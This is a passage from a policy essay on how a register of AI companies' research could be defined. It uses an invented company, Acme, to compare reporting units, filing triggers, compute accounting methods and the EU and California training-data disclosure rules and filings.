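The group expects its categories to survive major changes in how companies develop AI because they describe broad functions. That is plausible for safety work, but technical categories such as pre-training and post-training would probably become outdated sooner. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that when legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training compute. If models come to learn continuously while in use, the distinction between pre-training and post-training may disappear.

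The companies already publish some figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute, which is close to what the blueprint would require. OpenAI reports other measures, including how often agents complete tasks of various lengths, and argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Because each company chooses its own measures, readers can follow one company over time but can't easily compare two. Fixed categories would be most useful for comparing companies.

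### The whole company, with its largest efforts

A coverage rule, like the one on the American tax form for research credits, would combine a company-wide total with a list:

> A developer shall report its total research compute for the quarter and list its research efforts from largest to smallest until the listed efforts account for at least 80% of that total.

Acme could meet this requirement with four entries if it reported the small experiments as one group:

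| Entry | FLOP (×10²⁶) | Running total | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Small experiments, as a group | 1.5 | 3.5 | 58% |
| AI agents doing research | 0.7 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Post-training the research agent | 0.6 | 4.8 | 80% |

This short list reveals more about Acme's plans than the other filings do because it shows both lines about research automation, but that is partly luck. If the pre-training run had taken 5.0 instead of 2.0, the total would have been 9.0, the first three entries would have reached 80%, and the research agent would have dropped off the list even though its size hadn't changed.

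If Acme listed each experiment separately, the filing would grow to 606 entries, most of them about things like learning rates. The other six lines add up to 4.5, or 75%, so Acme would need another 0.3 to reach 4.8. An average experiment uses 0.0005, so Acme would have to list 600 of them.

A cap of 50 entries would keep the list readable but lower its coverage. Acme would list the six large lines and 44 experiments. The experiments add only 0.022, for a total of 4.522, or about 75%.

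The cap would also let Acme hide its research agent. Acme could describe the agent's post-training and the agents' research as 2,600 separate tasks, each about the size of a small experiment. The list would then contain the four remaining large lines and 46 small items, which Acme could choose because all the small items are the same size. Those 50 entries would cover 54% of the compute and might not mention research automation.

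Lumping projects together would work even without a cap. Under the departmental budget, foundation models come to 4.0 and applied post-training to 1.0. Together they cover 83%, so Acme could list only those two entries.

A coverage rule needs limits on how a company divides its work into entries. The law could require a separate entry for every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, counting consecutive runs from one checkpoint as one run. It could also forbid any entry from exceeding a quarter of the total unless it was a single run. Acme would then have to break up "foundation models" and list the research agent separately from the assistant. Companies could still group small jobs that share a purpose, with no limit on the number of groups.

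For Acme, the 20% that the rule leaves out comes to 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP, six times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Requiring an entry for anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, even after the list reaches 80%, would close most of this gap and add only three entries to Acme's list of four.

### Which companies would have to file

Whatever the unit, the law needs a trigger that determines who files. The first clause above uses the size of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for selecting companies by their own characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or compute. American regulators often supervise whole firms in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

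Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case on two events in September 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to more computation while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but they think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

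They also point to risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or an insider sabotaging safety systems. Much research doesn't belong to any one model either. Acme's 3,000 experiments don't descend from any model above a threshold, but they all take place at Acme.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal law with such a trigger. It would cover a developer that, together with its affiliates, had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. Affiliates include any company in which the developer controls at least 25% of the votes, so Acme couldn't avoid coverage by moving work to a subsidiary. Spending on outside contractors counts too. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress uses the same amount and period for its large developers.

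A trigger based on spending still requires someone to decide what counts as research. The draft covers expenditure "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, which it defines as work to build models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. If a company uses a cluster 55% for research and 45% for customers, the whole cost might count, and if the proportions are reversed, perhaps none of it would. This could decide whether the law applied to a company near the threshold, but it wouldn't matter for Acme. The main attraction of the approach is that these questions affect only borderline companies, while a model-based law raises them for every model.

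Spending has drawbacks as a trigger. A developer with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Accounts are also published after the money is spent. Under Ball's draft, a newly covered company would publish its safety framework within 120 days of the threshold first appearing in its audited financial statements. If it crossed the threshold in January and its auditors signed the year's accounts the following February, it could take about 17 months to publish the framework. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have defended compute thresholds as an initial filter, point out that a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever threshold a legislature sets now, and worry more that the threshold would eventually cover too many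 other models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has used both approaches. In a May letter to President Trump, the group cited Ball and Ramakrishnan and recommended covering any frontier developer that had spent $100 million on training compute in a year or had $500 million in annual AI revenue (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Its August blueprint requires both $100 million in annual training costs and a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, finished or in training. A company that spent billions on research without starting a run that large would be covered under the letter but not the blueprint.

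A research register would be better if meeting either the spending test or the compute test were enough. The spending test would cover companies whose work consists of many smaller runs, and the compute test would cover a new company as soon as it planned a giant one. Neither would reach a small developer with a cheap and powerful method, and it's hard to see how any trigger a company can calculate in advance would. The argument for company-based triggers is only about who files. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the content of the rules open, so a law could adopt their trigger and still choose any of the four units.

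### When a unit begins, changes and ends

Suppose Acme's engineers propose a second research agent in January. Leadership approves a budget in March, the first training run starts in April, and the project's total compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP in August. If reports are quarterly and the law counts a project from its proposal or budget approval, this one would first appear in the January–March filing. It would first appear in the April–June filing if the law counted from the first training run, and in the July–September filing if it counted from the compute threshold. The choice of starting point could therefore delay the first report by six months.

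Plans come earliest, but researchers propose many things that nobody pursues, and a company could avoid writing proposals down. Budget approval is a better starting point. It leaves a dated record, it happens before most of the spending, and there aren't many approvals to report. Ball's draft would have developers describe their controls for authorising training runs, and those controls could provide a similar record for work without its own budget.

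Some projects never get formal approval because they grow out of an experiment, and a company could also approve one large reserve and hand out compute from it informally. The law would therefore need a backup to the approval date, such as starting a unit at budget approval or when related work had used 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever came first. For Acme, 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 20 average experiments, or one six-hundredth of its research compute for the quarter.

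The European guidelines start a model's lifecycle later, at the large pre-training run, although providers are expected to estimate the compute before that run begins. That starting point is reasonable for a law about models, but a research register that used it would leave out the months in which a company decides what to build.

Once a unit is on the register, the company needs to know which changes it must report before the next quarterly filing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would require notice within four business days of any material shift in research automation, with measurements of the change and an account of any safety measures it triggered. The blueprint doesn't define "material". Its main text counts the four days from when the company discovers the change, but a summary table counts them from the change itself. For a gradual change, either date could be hard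 to identify.

Securities law treats information as material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that standard disclosures, modeled on financial reporting, could build trust in AI much as they did in securities markets. But investors and the public care about different things. If Acme stopped having people approve its agents' training runs, the saving might be too small to interest a shareholder, but a regulator would want to know that same week.

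Numerical triggers would be clearer, but a company could make large gains without setting them off if the gains came slowly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the rise was steady, the rate rose just under ten percentage points a quarter. A rule that required notice of a ten-point change within a quarter would never have applied, even though the rate doubled. A rule that measured change since the last notice would have required a new one after about three months.

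The choice of measure also matters. From September to October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62%. A rule based on usage would have required notice immediately, and might have kept requiring it every month until officials stopped paying attention.

No number would reveal a change of aim. When Acme's team realised that its bug-fixing model was good at choosing experiments and changed the goal, the compute stayed the same. A workable list of material changes would include:

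- a new main aim
- planned compute at least 50% above the last filing
- a merger with another unit, or a split
- a move to a contractor or affiliate
- the removal of a step at which a person approved the agents' work

Ball's draft leaves more to the companies. They would have to explain how they decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests, and the Federal Trade Commission could later set its own definition of "substantial modification".

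A unit's end is easy to manipulate, because a company could close a project and reopen it under another name. Release is a poor end date for research, since the European guidelines are surely right that development continues after a model reaches the market, and an internal tool may never be released. A law could instead end a unit when leadership cancels it or when it has used no compute for two consecutive quarters. The company would then file a final entry saying whether the work succeeded, failed or moved elsewhere, and which units took over its models and data. Each unit would keep one identification number throughout, and any successor would list that number as its parent's. The number would also stop readers from mistaking a training run that spans two quarters for two projects.

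### The four definitions compared

The figures assume that Acme complies with each clause as drafted, with synthetic data included in the lineage.

| Unit | Acme's entries | Research compute covered | Is the research agent visible? | How to hide it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | 1 | 58% | Only if the report describes each branch | Distil it into a fresh model | Count models that learn from another's outputs |
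| Management units | Depends on the budget; 4 if by department | 100% | Only if leadership budgets for it separately | Reorganise | Keep budget papers and refile old figures |
| Activity categories | 4 | 100% | No, though the share of autonomous work is a hint | Move work between categories | Add a subcategory for research systems |
| Whole company with 80% coverage | 4 with experiments grouped; 606 without | 80% | Yes, as the last entry needed | Lump it into a larger entry, or split it if there is a cap | List every run above 10²⁵ FLOP and group small jobs by purpose |

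Activity categories and a coverage rule would work better together than alone. The categories would account for all the compute in a form readers could compare across companies, and the coverage rule would identify the largest efforts. The names of those efforts could come from management units, and links to parent models would show which efforts depended on the same earlier training.

Under that combination, Acme would report a total of 6.0 in four categories and then list all seven lines, since each is above 10²⁵ FLOP once the small experiments are grouped. If the experiments had several purposes, they would form several groups and the list would be a little longer. The filing would be short for a company that spends billions of dollars on research, and Acme could not easily omit the research agent without breaking the law. But a rival could compare its figures with Acme's only if both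 companies measured compute the same way and had the same rule for a base model that several entries share.

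## Reporting compute

A company can estimate how many operations its research took from either the models it trained or the chips it used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose either method when they check whether a model meets the AI Act's compute thresholds. The two methods can produce different estimates for the same work, and both still require decisions about which work to count and which project a shared model's compute should be assigned to.

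### Counting from the model

For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction during training. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP. Acme's average small experiment uses about two-thirds as much compute.

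The formula suits pre-training because engineers choose both numbers before the run starts. It works less well for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, as many large ones now do. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion on each token, counting all of them would overstate its compute 20-fold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, called for counting only the active parameters. The final guidelines limit the formula to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

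Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the formula, because a model may train on only a few of its attempts (called rollouts) at each task. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters makes 64 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and trains on the best eight. The formula gives 4.8×10¹⁶ FLOP for training on those eight. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing all 64 attempts takes another 1.3×10¹⁷ FLOP. The formula misses about 73% of the combined compute. It also leaves out the compute used by any models that grade the attempts, and the extra work of handling very long texts. A company could add a term for generation, but only if it had counted every token its model produced.

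### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time they ran. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose Acme keeps 200,000 chips on research for a 90-day quarter, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at an average utilisation of 40%:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2×10²⁶ FLOP

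Acme's seven lines of research add up to 6.0×10²⁶. The gap means little, since a utilisation of 38.6% would remove it.

This method counts rollouts, failed runs and everything else the chips do. Its weakness is that the company has to estimate utilisation. At 30% Acme's total would be 4.7×10²⁶, and at 50% it would be 7.8×10²⁶. Companies could also define utilisation differently. Some training software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the Commission lets developers leave out the repeated work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting every operation the hardware carries out, even multiplications by zero, because exceptions give developers ways to understate a model's compute.

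Changes in number format can distort the total too. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second when each number has half as many bits, and the Commission counts all operations equally. If Acme moved all its work to a format with half as many bits and kept utilisation at 40%, its reported compute would double to 12.4×10²⁶ FLOP without any more chips or time.

A register could avoid much of this trouble by asking for chip-hours, by chip type, as well as FLOP. Acme's quarter comes to 432 million chip-hours, a figure that doesn't depend on utilisation or precision. Companies probably also keep better records of chip-hours than of FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that developers don't necessarily track the exact compute they use in training, while Chan and colleagues expect meticulous records. Both could be right, because a company may know exactly how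 long each team had each chip without knowing how many operations the chips performed.

The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, provided the developer documents its method and assumptions. The draft had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. A 30% margin is fine for checking whether a model is far above a threshold, but it would make a quarterly register hard to use. If Acme reported 6.0×10²⁶, the true figure could be from 4.2×10²⁶ to 7.8×10²⁶, so its research compute could grow by half between two quarters without any change in the filing. Requiring each company to use the same method each quarter, and to recalculate old figures if it changes method, would probably help readers more than a tighter margin.

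### Which work counts

California's SB 53 gives little detail on which work to count beyond a model's original training run and later modifications. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Activity | Counts under SB 53? | Counts under the Commission's guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
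| Rollouts the model never trains on | Unclear, but probably part of reinforcement learning | Probably, since discarded synthetic data counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Unclear | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Failed runs and small experiments | Unclear, but probably not | No, if they helped only by teaching people something |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | Unclear, but probably not | No |
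| Testing a model | Unclear, but probably not | No, if it doesn't improve the model |
| Running AI agents that do research | Unclear, but probably not | Unclear |

For synthetic data, the Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer had to make them to find the 10. The compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own dataset and then training on it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count any data the developer released in roughly the six months before work on the model began.

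One argument against counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is that much of the data never reaches a training run, so a company can't say which model it belongs to. This is a problem for a law about models, but a research register could list data generation on its own line, as Acme's accounts do.

Distillation produces the largest gap. Suppose Acme spends 4×10²⁴ FLOP generating solutions with its research agent and another 4×10²⁴ training a small model to imitate them. Under the Commission's guidance, the small model's training compute is 8×10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. This leaves out the agent's own pre-training and post-training, which took 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30 times as much. Casper and colleagues would count that too. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1,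 from which V3 partly learned. They credited the Commission's draft with counting such teacher models, but the final guidance excludes them.

The exception for failed experiments covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training technique. If an AI agent runs experiments and uses the results to change the training code, no human may have learned anything. On a literal reading, those experiments might count towards the next model's training compute, even though the same experiments run by a person would not. The Commission presumably didn't intend this, and could change the wording, since it describes its list of exceptions as open to revision.

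Most of these exceptions make sense for deciding which models are large enough to regulate. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that a developer doesn't skip safety work to stay below a threshold. A research register should count the exempted work too, because its purpose is to show everything a company is working on. SB 53 would count only about half of Acme's research compute, and the Commission's guidance slightly more. The omitted compute includes nearly all the experiments and the agents. The omissions could be even larger at a real company, as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests.

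The register should therefore count every operation that goes into developing AI, including failures and safety work, and label each kind. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that would suit this purpose. For each activity, the developer would describe what it did and why, show the calculation, justify any estimates or exemptions, and give both the compute and the cost. Cost is useful when a company buys in part of its work, because the company may not know how much compute a contractor or another company's model used, but it will have the invoice. Hiring people to write training data is expensive but uses almost no compute, so a project built on such data would look small if the company reported only FLOP.

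### Dividing a shared run

Acme's automated-research programme includes the research agent's post-training and the agents already at work. Its size depends on how much of the 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP pre-training run shared by the research agent and the general assistant counts towards it. If none does, the programme used 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, or 22% of Acme's research compute. If half does, it used 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP, or 38%.

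Accountants have a similar problem when an oil refinery makes petrol and diesel from the same barrel. They can divide the cost of the oil by a consistent rule, but there is no fact about how much of that cost the diesel caused. The table shows what Acme's figures would be under several rules.

| Rule for the pre-training run | Automated-research programme (×10²⁶ FLOP) | Share of total | What the rule distorts |
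|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant bears all of it | 1.3 | 22% | Makes the programme look cheap, and lets the company choose which project pays |
| Equal shares | 2.3 | 38% | Depends on how many projects the company lists |
| In proportion to post-training compute | 2.5 | 42% | Gives little of the run to projects with cheap post-training, even important ones |
| The programme bears all of it | 3.3 | 55% | Makes the assistant look cheap |
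| Each project counts all of it | 3.3 | 55% | Counts the run twice, so entries add up to 8.0 instead of 6.0 |
| Neither bears it, and the run has its own entry | 1.3, plus a link to the base model | 22% | Understates the programme if readers ignore the link |

Equal shares would be the easiest rule to manipulate. If Acme described the assistant as three products, four projects would share the run, and the compute attributed to the automated-research programme would fall from 2.3×10²⁶ to 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30% of the total.

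Another option is to divide the run's compute between the resulting systems according to how much each is later used. But customers might use the assistant far more than Acme's researchers use their agent, so nearly all the compute would be assigned to the assistant. The figures would also keep changing with usage, so if customers left, the research programme would appear to have grown.

A separate entry for the shared run is the best choice for a register, because it keeps the total correct and doesn't require the company to invent a percentage. The filing would give the programme's direct compute, 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP, and name the base model as a parent. A reader could work out that the programme used between 22% and 55% of Acme's research compute, depending on how much of the shared run is counted towards it. A regulator that needed one number, say for a cap on automated research, would still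 have to choose and defend a rule for dividing the run.

Acme's other shared work, on synthetic data and small experiments, used another 2.0×10²⁶ FLOP and may also have helped the research agent. If all of that also counted towards the programme, the top of the range for the programme's share would rise to 88%.

Quarterly figures can also leave out compute that a project depends on. Suppose that next quarter Acme trains a second research agent from the same base model. Because pre-training is already finished, the filing would show only the new agent's post-training. The agent would then seem to need much less compute than an identical one at a company that had to train its base model that quarter. A quarterly figure should still include only compute used in that quarter, or the totals would be wrong, but the entry could separately give the cumulative compute used to develop the model, including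 in past quarters.

### Compute by activity and as a share of spending

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) separates compute accounting, which estimates how much compute a cloud customer used, from workload classification, which works out what the customer used it for. A total is useful even without classification because it sets an upper limit on the compute any single workload could have used. But Acme's total would not show whether it used the compute that quarter for safety research or for automating its staff's work.

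In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed a measure that requires both. Their compute distribution metric is how much FLOP a company uses for each of seven activities: pre-training, mid-training (further training between pre-training and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running models for the company's own staff, including as coding and research agents. If internal inference grows faster than the compute that serves customers, AI systems are probably doing more of the research, but if both double, the company may simply have grown.

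Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as moderate to high. They suggest sorting the compute into these categories with software that labels each job when someone submits it to a computing cluster, and a second classifier that labels the logs of internal agents and chats. Automatic labels would save staff a lot of work, but two companies' classifiers could still label the same kind of job differently, one as an experiment and the other as an evaluation. A better algorithm could also reduce the compute used for an activity even if the company does just as much of it.

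Their other financial measure, the capital share of AI research spending, is simpler:

compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Compute's share of total spending, which also includes staff and everything else, should rise if AI systems take over work that people used to do. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly feasible, since companies already separate these costs for budgets and taxes, and existing tax definitions of research could make the figures easier to compare.

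The capital share can also change for reasons other than automation. Suppose Acme spends $1 billion on research compute in a quarter and $250 million on staff and other costs, a capital share of 80%. If chip rental prices then fall by 25%, the same compute costs $750 million and the share falls to 75%, even if Acme's agents are doing more of the research than before. A larger pre-training run would raise the share even if no more of the research were automated. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend reading the metric together with the compute distribution, which can show whether the extra money went to training or to running agents.

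The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for both the compute distribution and the capital share, perhaps publishing only industry totals, because compute figures reveal how a company's resources compare with its rivals' and how productive its research is. It rates the compute distribution as highly sensitive and notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The capital share is only moderately sensitive because it doesn't directly reveal techniques or capabilities. Industry totals would be useful for following the pace of automation, but they wouldn't show the public which company was responsible for a change.

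### Compute as a measure of capability and of effort

A common objection to rules based on compute is that training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". A developer can get more from a finished model by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. The paper concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own for a whole system of regulation.

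*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, that distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

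The best statistical evidence is more favourable to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training compute, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own techniques on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

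That figure describes how the best models improved, but it is a poor basis for comparing two particular models. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a factor of 7.5, so compute accounts for most of the improvement there. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency within companies, even after accounting for release dates. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

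The study may already be out of date for the newest models. Its data end in March 2025, and it estimates compute with the 6 × P × D formula, which misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. It is therefore weak evidence about models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. But it suggests that a company without a lot of compute was unlikely to reach the frontier, which is roughly the assumption behind a screening threshold.

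A research register would use compute to measure effort, so it depends less on the link between compute and capability. A chip running one project's experiments can't run another's, so the way a company divides its chips is evidence of its priorities even if the research fails. If Acme increased its automated-research programme's share of compute from 5% to 22% in a year, that would be worth knowing whether or not the research agents worked. The register would also count the compute that agents use while doing research, so it would record some of the shift from training to inference that *Beyond Training* describes.

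Compute can still be a poor measure of effort. If Acme found a way to run the same experiments with half the compute, its reported effort would fall even though its researchers were doing as much as before. A team of 50 excellent researchers with few chips would look unimportant, so it would be useful to report staff numbers too. Small projects can also matter a great deal. A fine-tuning project that used 1% of Acme's pre-training compute would use 2×10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3% of the quarter's research compute. It could turn a general model into a capable researcher, yet it would fall well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which a training run would need its own entry.

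## Reporting training data

The compute figures for the invented company Acme show how much work went into its research agent, but not what the agent was learning to do, which the training data would often show. California and the European Union already require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and frontier developers' first summaries give some idea of what such a requirement produces.

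### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before a developer offers Californians a new or substantially modified generative AI system, it must describe the system's training data on its website. "Training" includes testing and fine-tuning. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve items, which fall into four groups:

- **Origin:** who supplied or owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and when it first used them
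- **Content:** the number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers, and their types
- **Legal status:** whether the datasets include protected intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- **Use:** how and why the developer cleaned or changed the data, whether it used synthetic data, and "how the datasets further the intended purpose" of the system

The duty to explain how data serve a purpose would be the most useful of these in a research register. A company that trained a model on thousands of records of machine-learning experiments, for example, would have to explain why.

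How much it would have to explain is unclear. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the bill originally required a "description of each dataset", which the legislature replaced with a "high-level summary". The firm argues that lumping all the datasets into a single summary would still defeat the law's purpose, because a list of owners is of little use if readers can't tell who supplied which data.

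OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems together in five short paragraphs. OpenAI describes the data's purpose as helping its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any dataset. It gives only one start date for data collection, about 2018, and one date for the first use of its datasets, 2021, so a reader can't tell what it has added since.

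Anthropic's filing is longer and goes through the items one by one. But Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two filings, found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes Anthropic as reporting "billions of tokens" of data, although Meta had used 15 trillion tokens to train a model in 2024. Johnston also found no dates of first use. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston could not find it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston criticizes the filing harshly but thinks it may be the best of its kind.

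Goodwin expected other developers to copy these early filings or wait for the courts to rule on xAI's lawsuit to overturn the law. As of January, California had not explained how much detail a high-level summary needs.

### The European template

The EU gives developers less discretion, because every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in the same form. The form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), has three sections. The first identifies the provider, the model and any earlier model it modifies, and gives the size of the training data in broad ranges. The second describes the data's sources, and the third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

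For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The cutoffs between bands are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The middle band for text spans a 10,000-fold range, and a company whose text data grew from 11 trillion tokens to 100 trillion would report the same band both times.

The detail required about each source varies a great deal:

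| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
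| User data | Whether it came from the model or from other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about any others |
| Anything else, including human-generated data for reinforcement learning | A description in prose |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that went into the model. A provider that used 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would be 2.5% of the total. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get below the limit. It doesn't require providers to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

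The form requires the most detail about data that anyone can download and the least about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know what they agreed to. This makes sense for copyright, which the summary is mainly meant to address. Someone trying to follow research needs nearly the opposite, because every frontier developer trains on the web, while a contract for 50,000 expert-written laboratory protocols would suggest a new direction.

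### What the European filings contain

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. OpenAI ticked the top size band for all four kinds of data. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and it didn't specify which editions it used. It described types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of listing domains. The form has yes and no boxes for whether the provider has licensed data from rightsholders, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other".

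OpenAI also reports that it crawled the web from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company didn't exist until December 2015, and in California it reported that it started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date might refer to old pages that OpenAI obtained later, but a reader can't tell from either filing.

The synthetic data entry is the most informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated training data for Astra. A reader could not have learned this from the statement elsewhere in the form that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. But OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it doesn't name, to produce examples for reasoning, coding and other skills. It says experienced professionals helped create data representing "real-world knowledge work". A reader could guess from this that OpenAI wanted Astra to be good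 at office work, but could not tell whether OpenAI trained it to do AI research.

Other frontier developers disclose even less about synthetic data. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reviewed Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In its notes, titled *Claude Opus 5*, the lab says that Anthropic named no dataset except Common Crawl and did not list the models that made its synthetic data or the services that supplied user data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. The lab objects that summaries covering a whole model family make it hard to tell which data went into which model.

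The enforcement deadline clearly affected whether companies filed. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began, although the model had been on sale since December. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. The lab counts another 46 models that appear to need a summary and don't have one.

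Enforcement seems to have had less effect on the content of the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method with 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues devised. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Apertus, an open Swiss model, has an A and an A+, so a developer can complete the form well, at least if it has little to hide from competitors. The lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the websites it crawled.

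These grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether its answers are true. The method also treats optional fields as mandatory, so a summary can meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. A provider can also score well without revealing much. Bria AI, for example, scored 95% for usefulness in the January assessment with a model trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

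The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers on what they disclose about their models, including data, compute and use. In the December 2025 edition the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the weakest areas. The fall may partly reflect changes to some of the questions and the addition of companies. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's entry for Anthropic, lists the company's data sources as crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and synthetic generation, an answer that most large AI companies could also give.

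### Why neither law covers research

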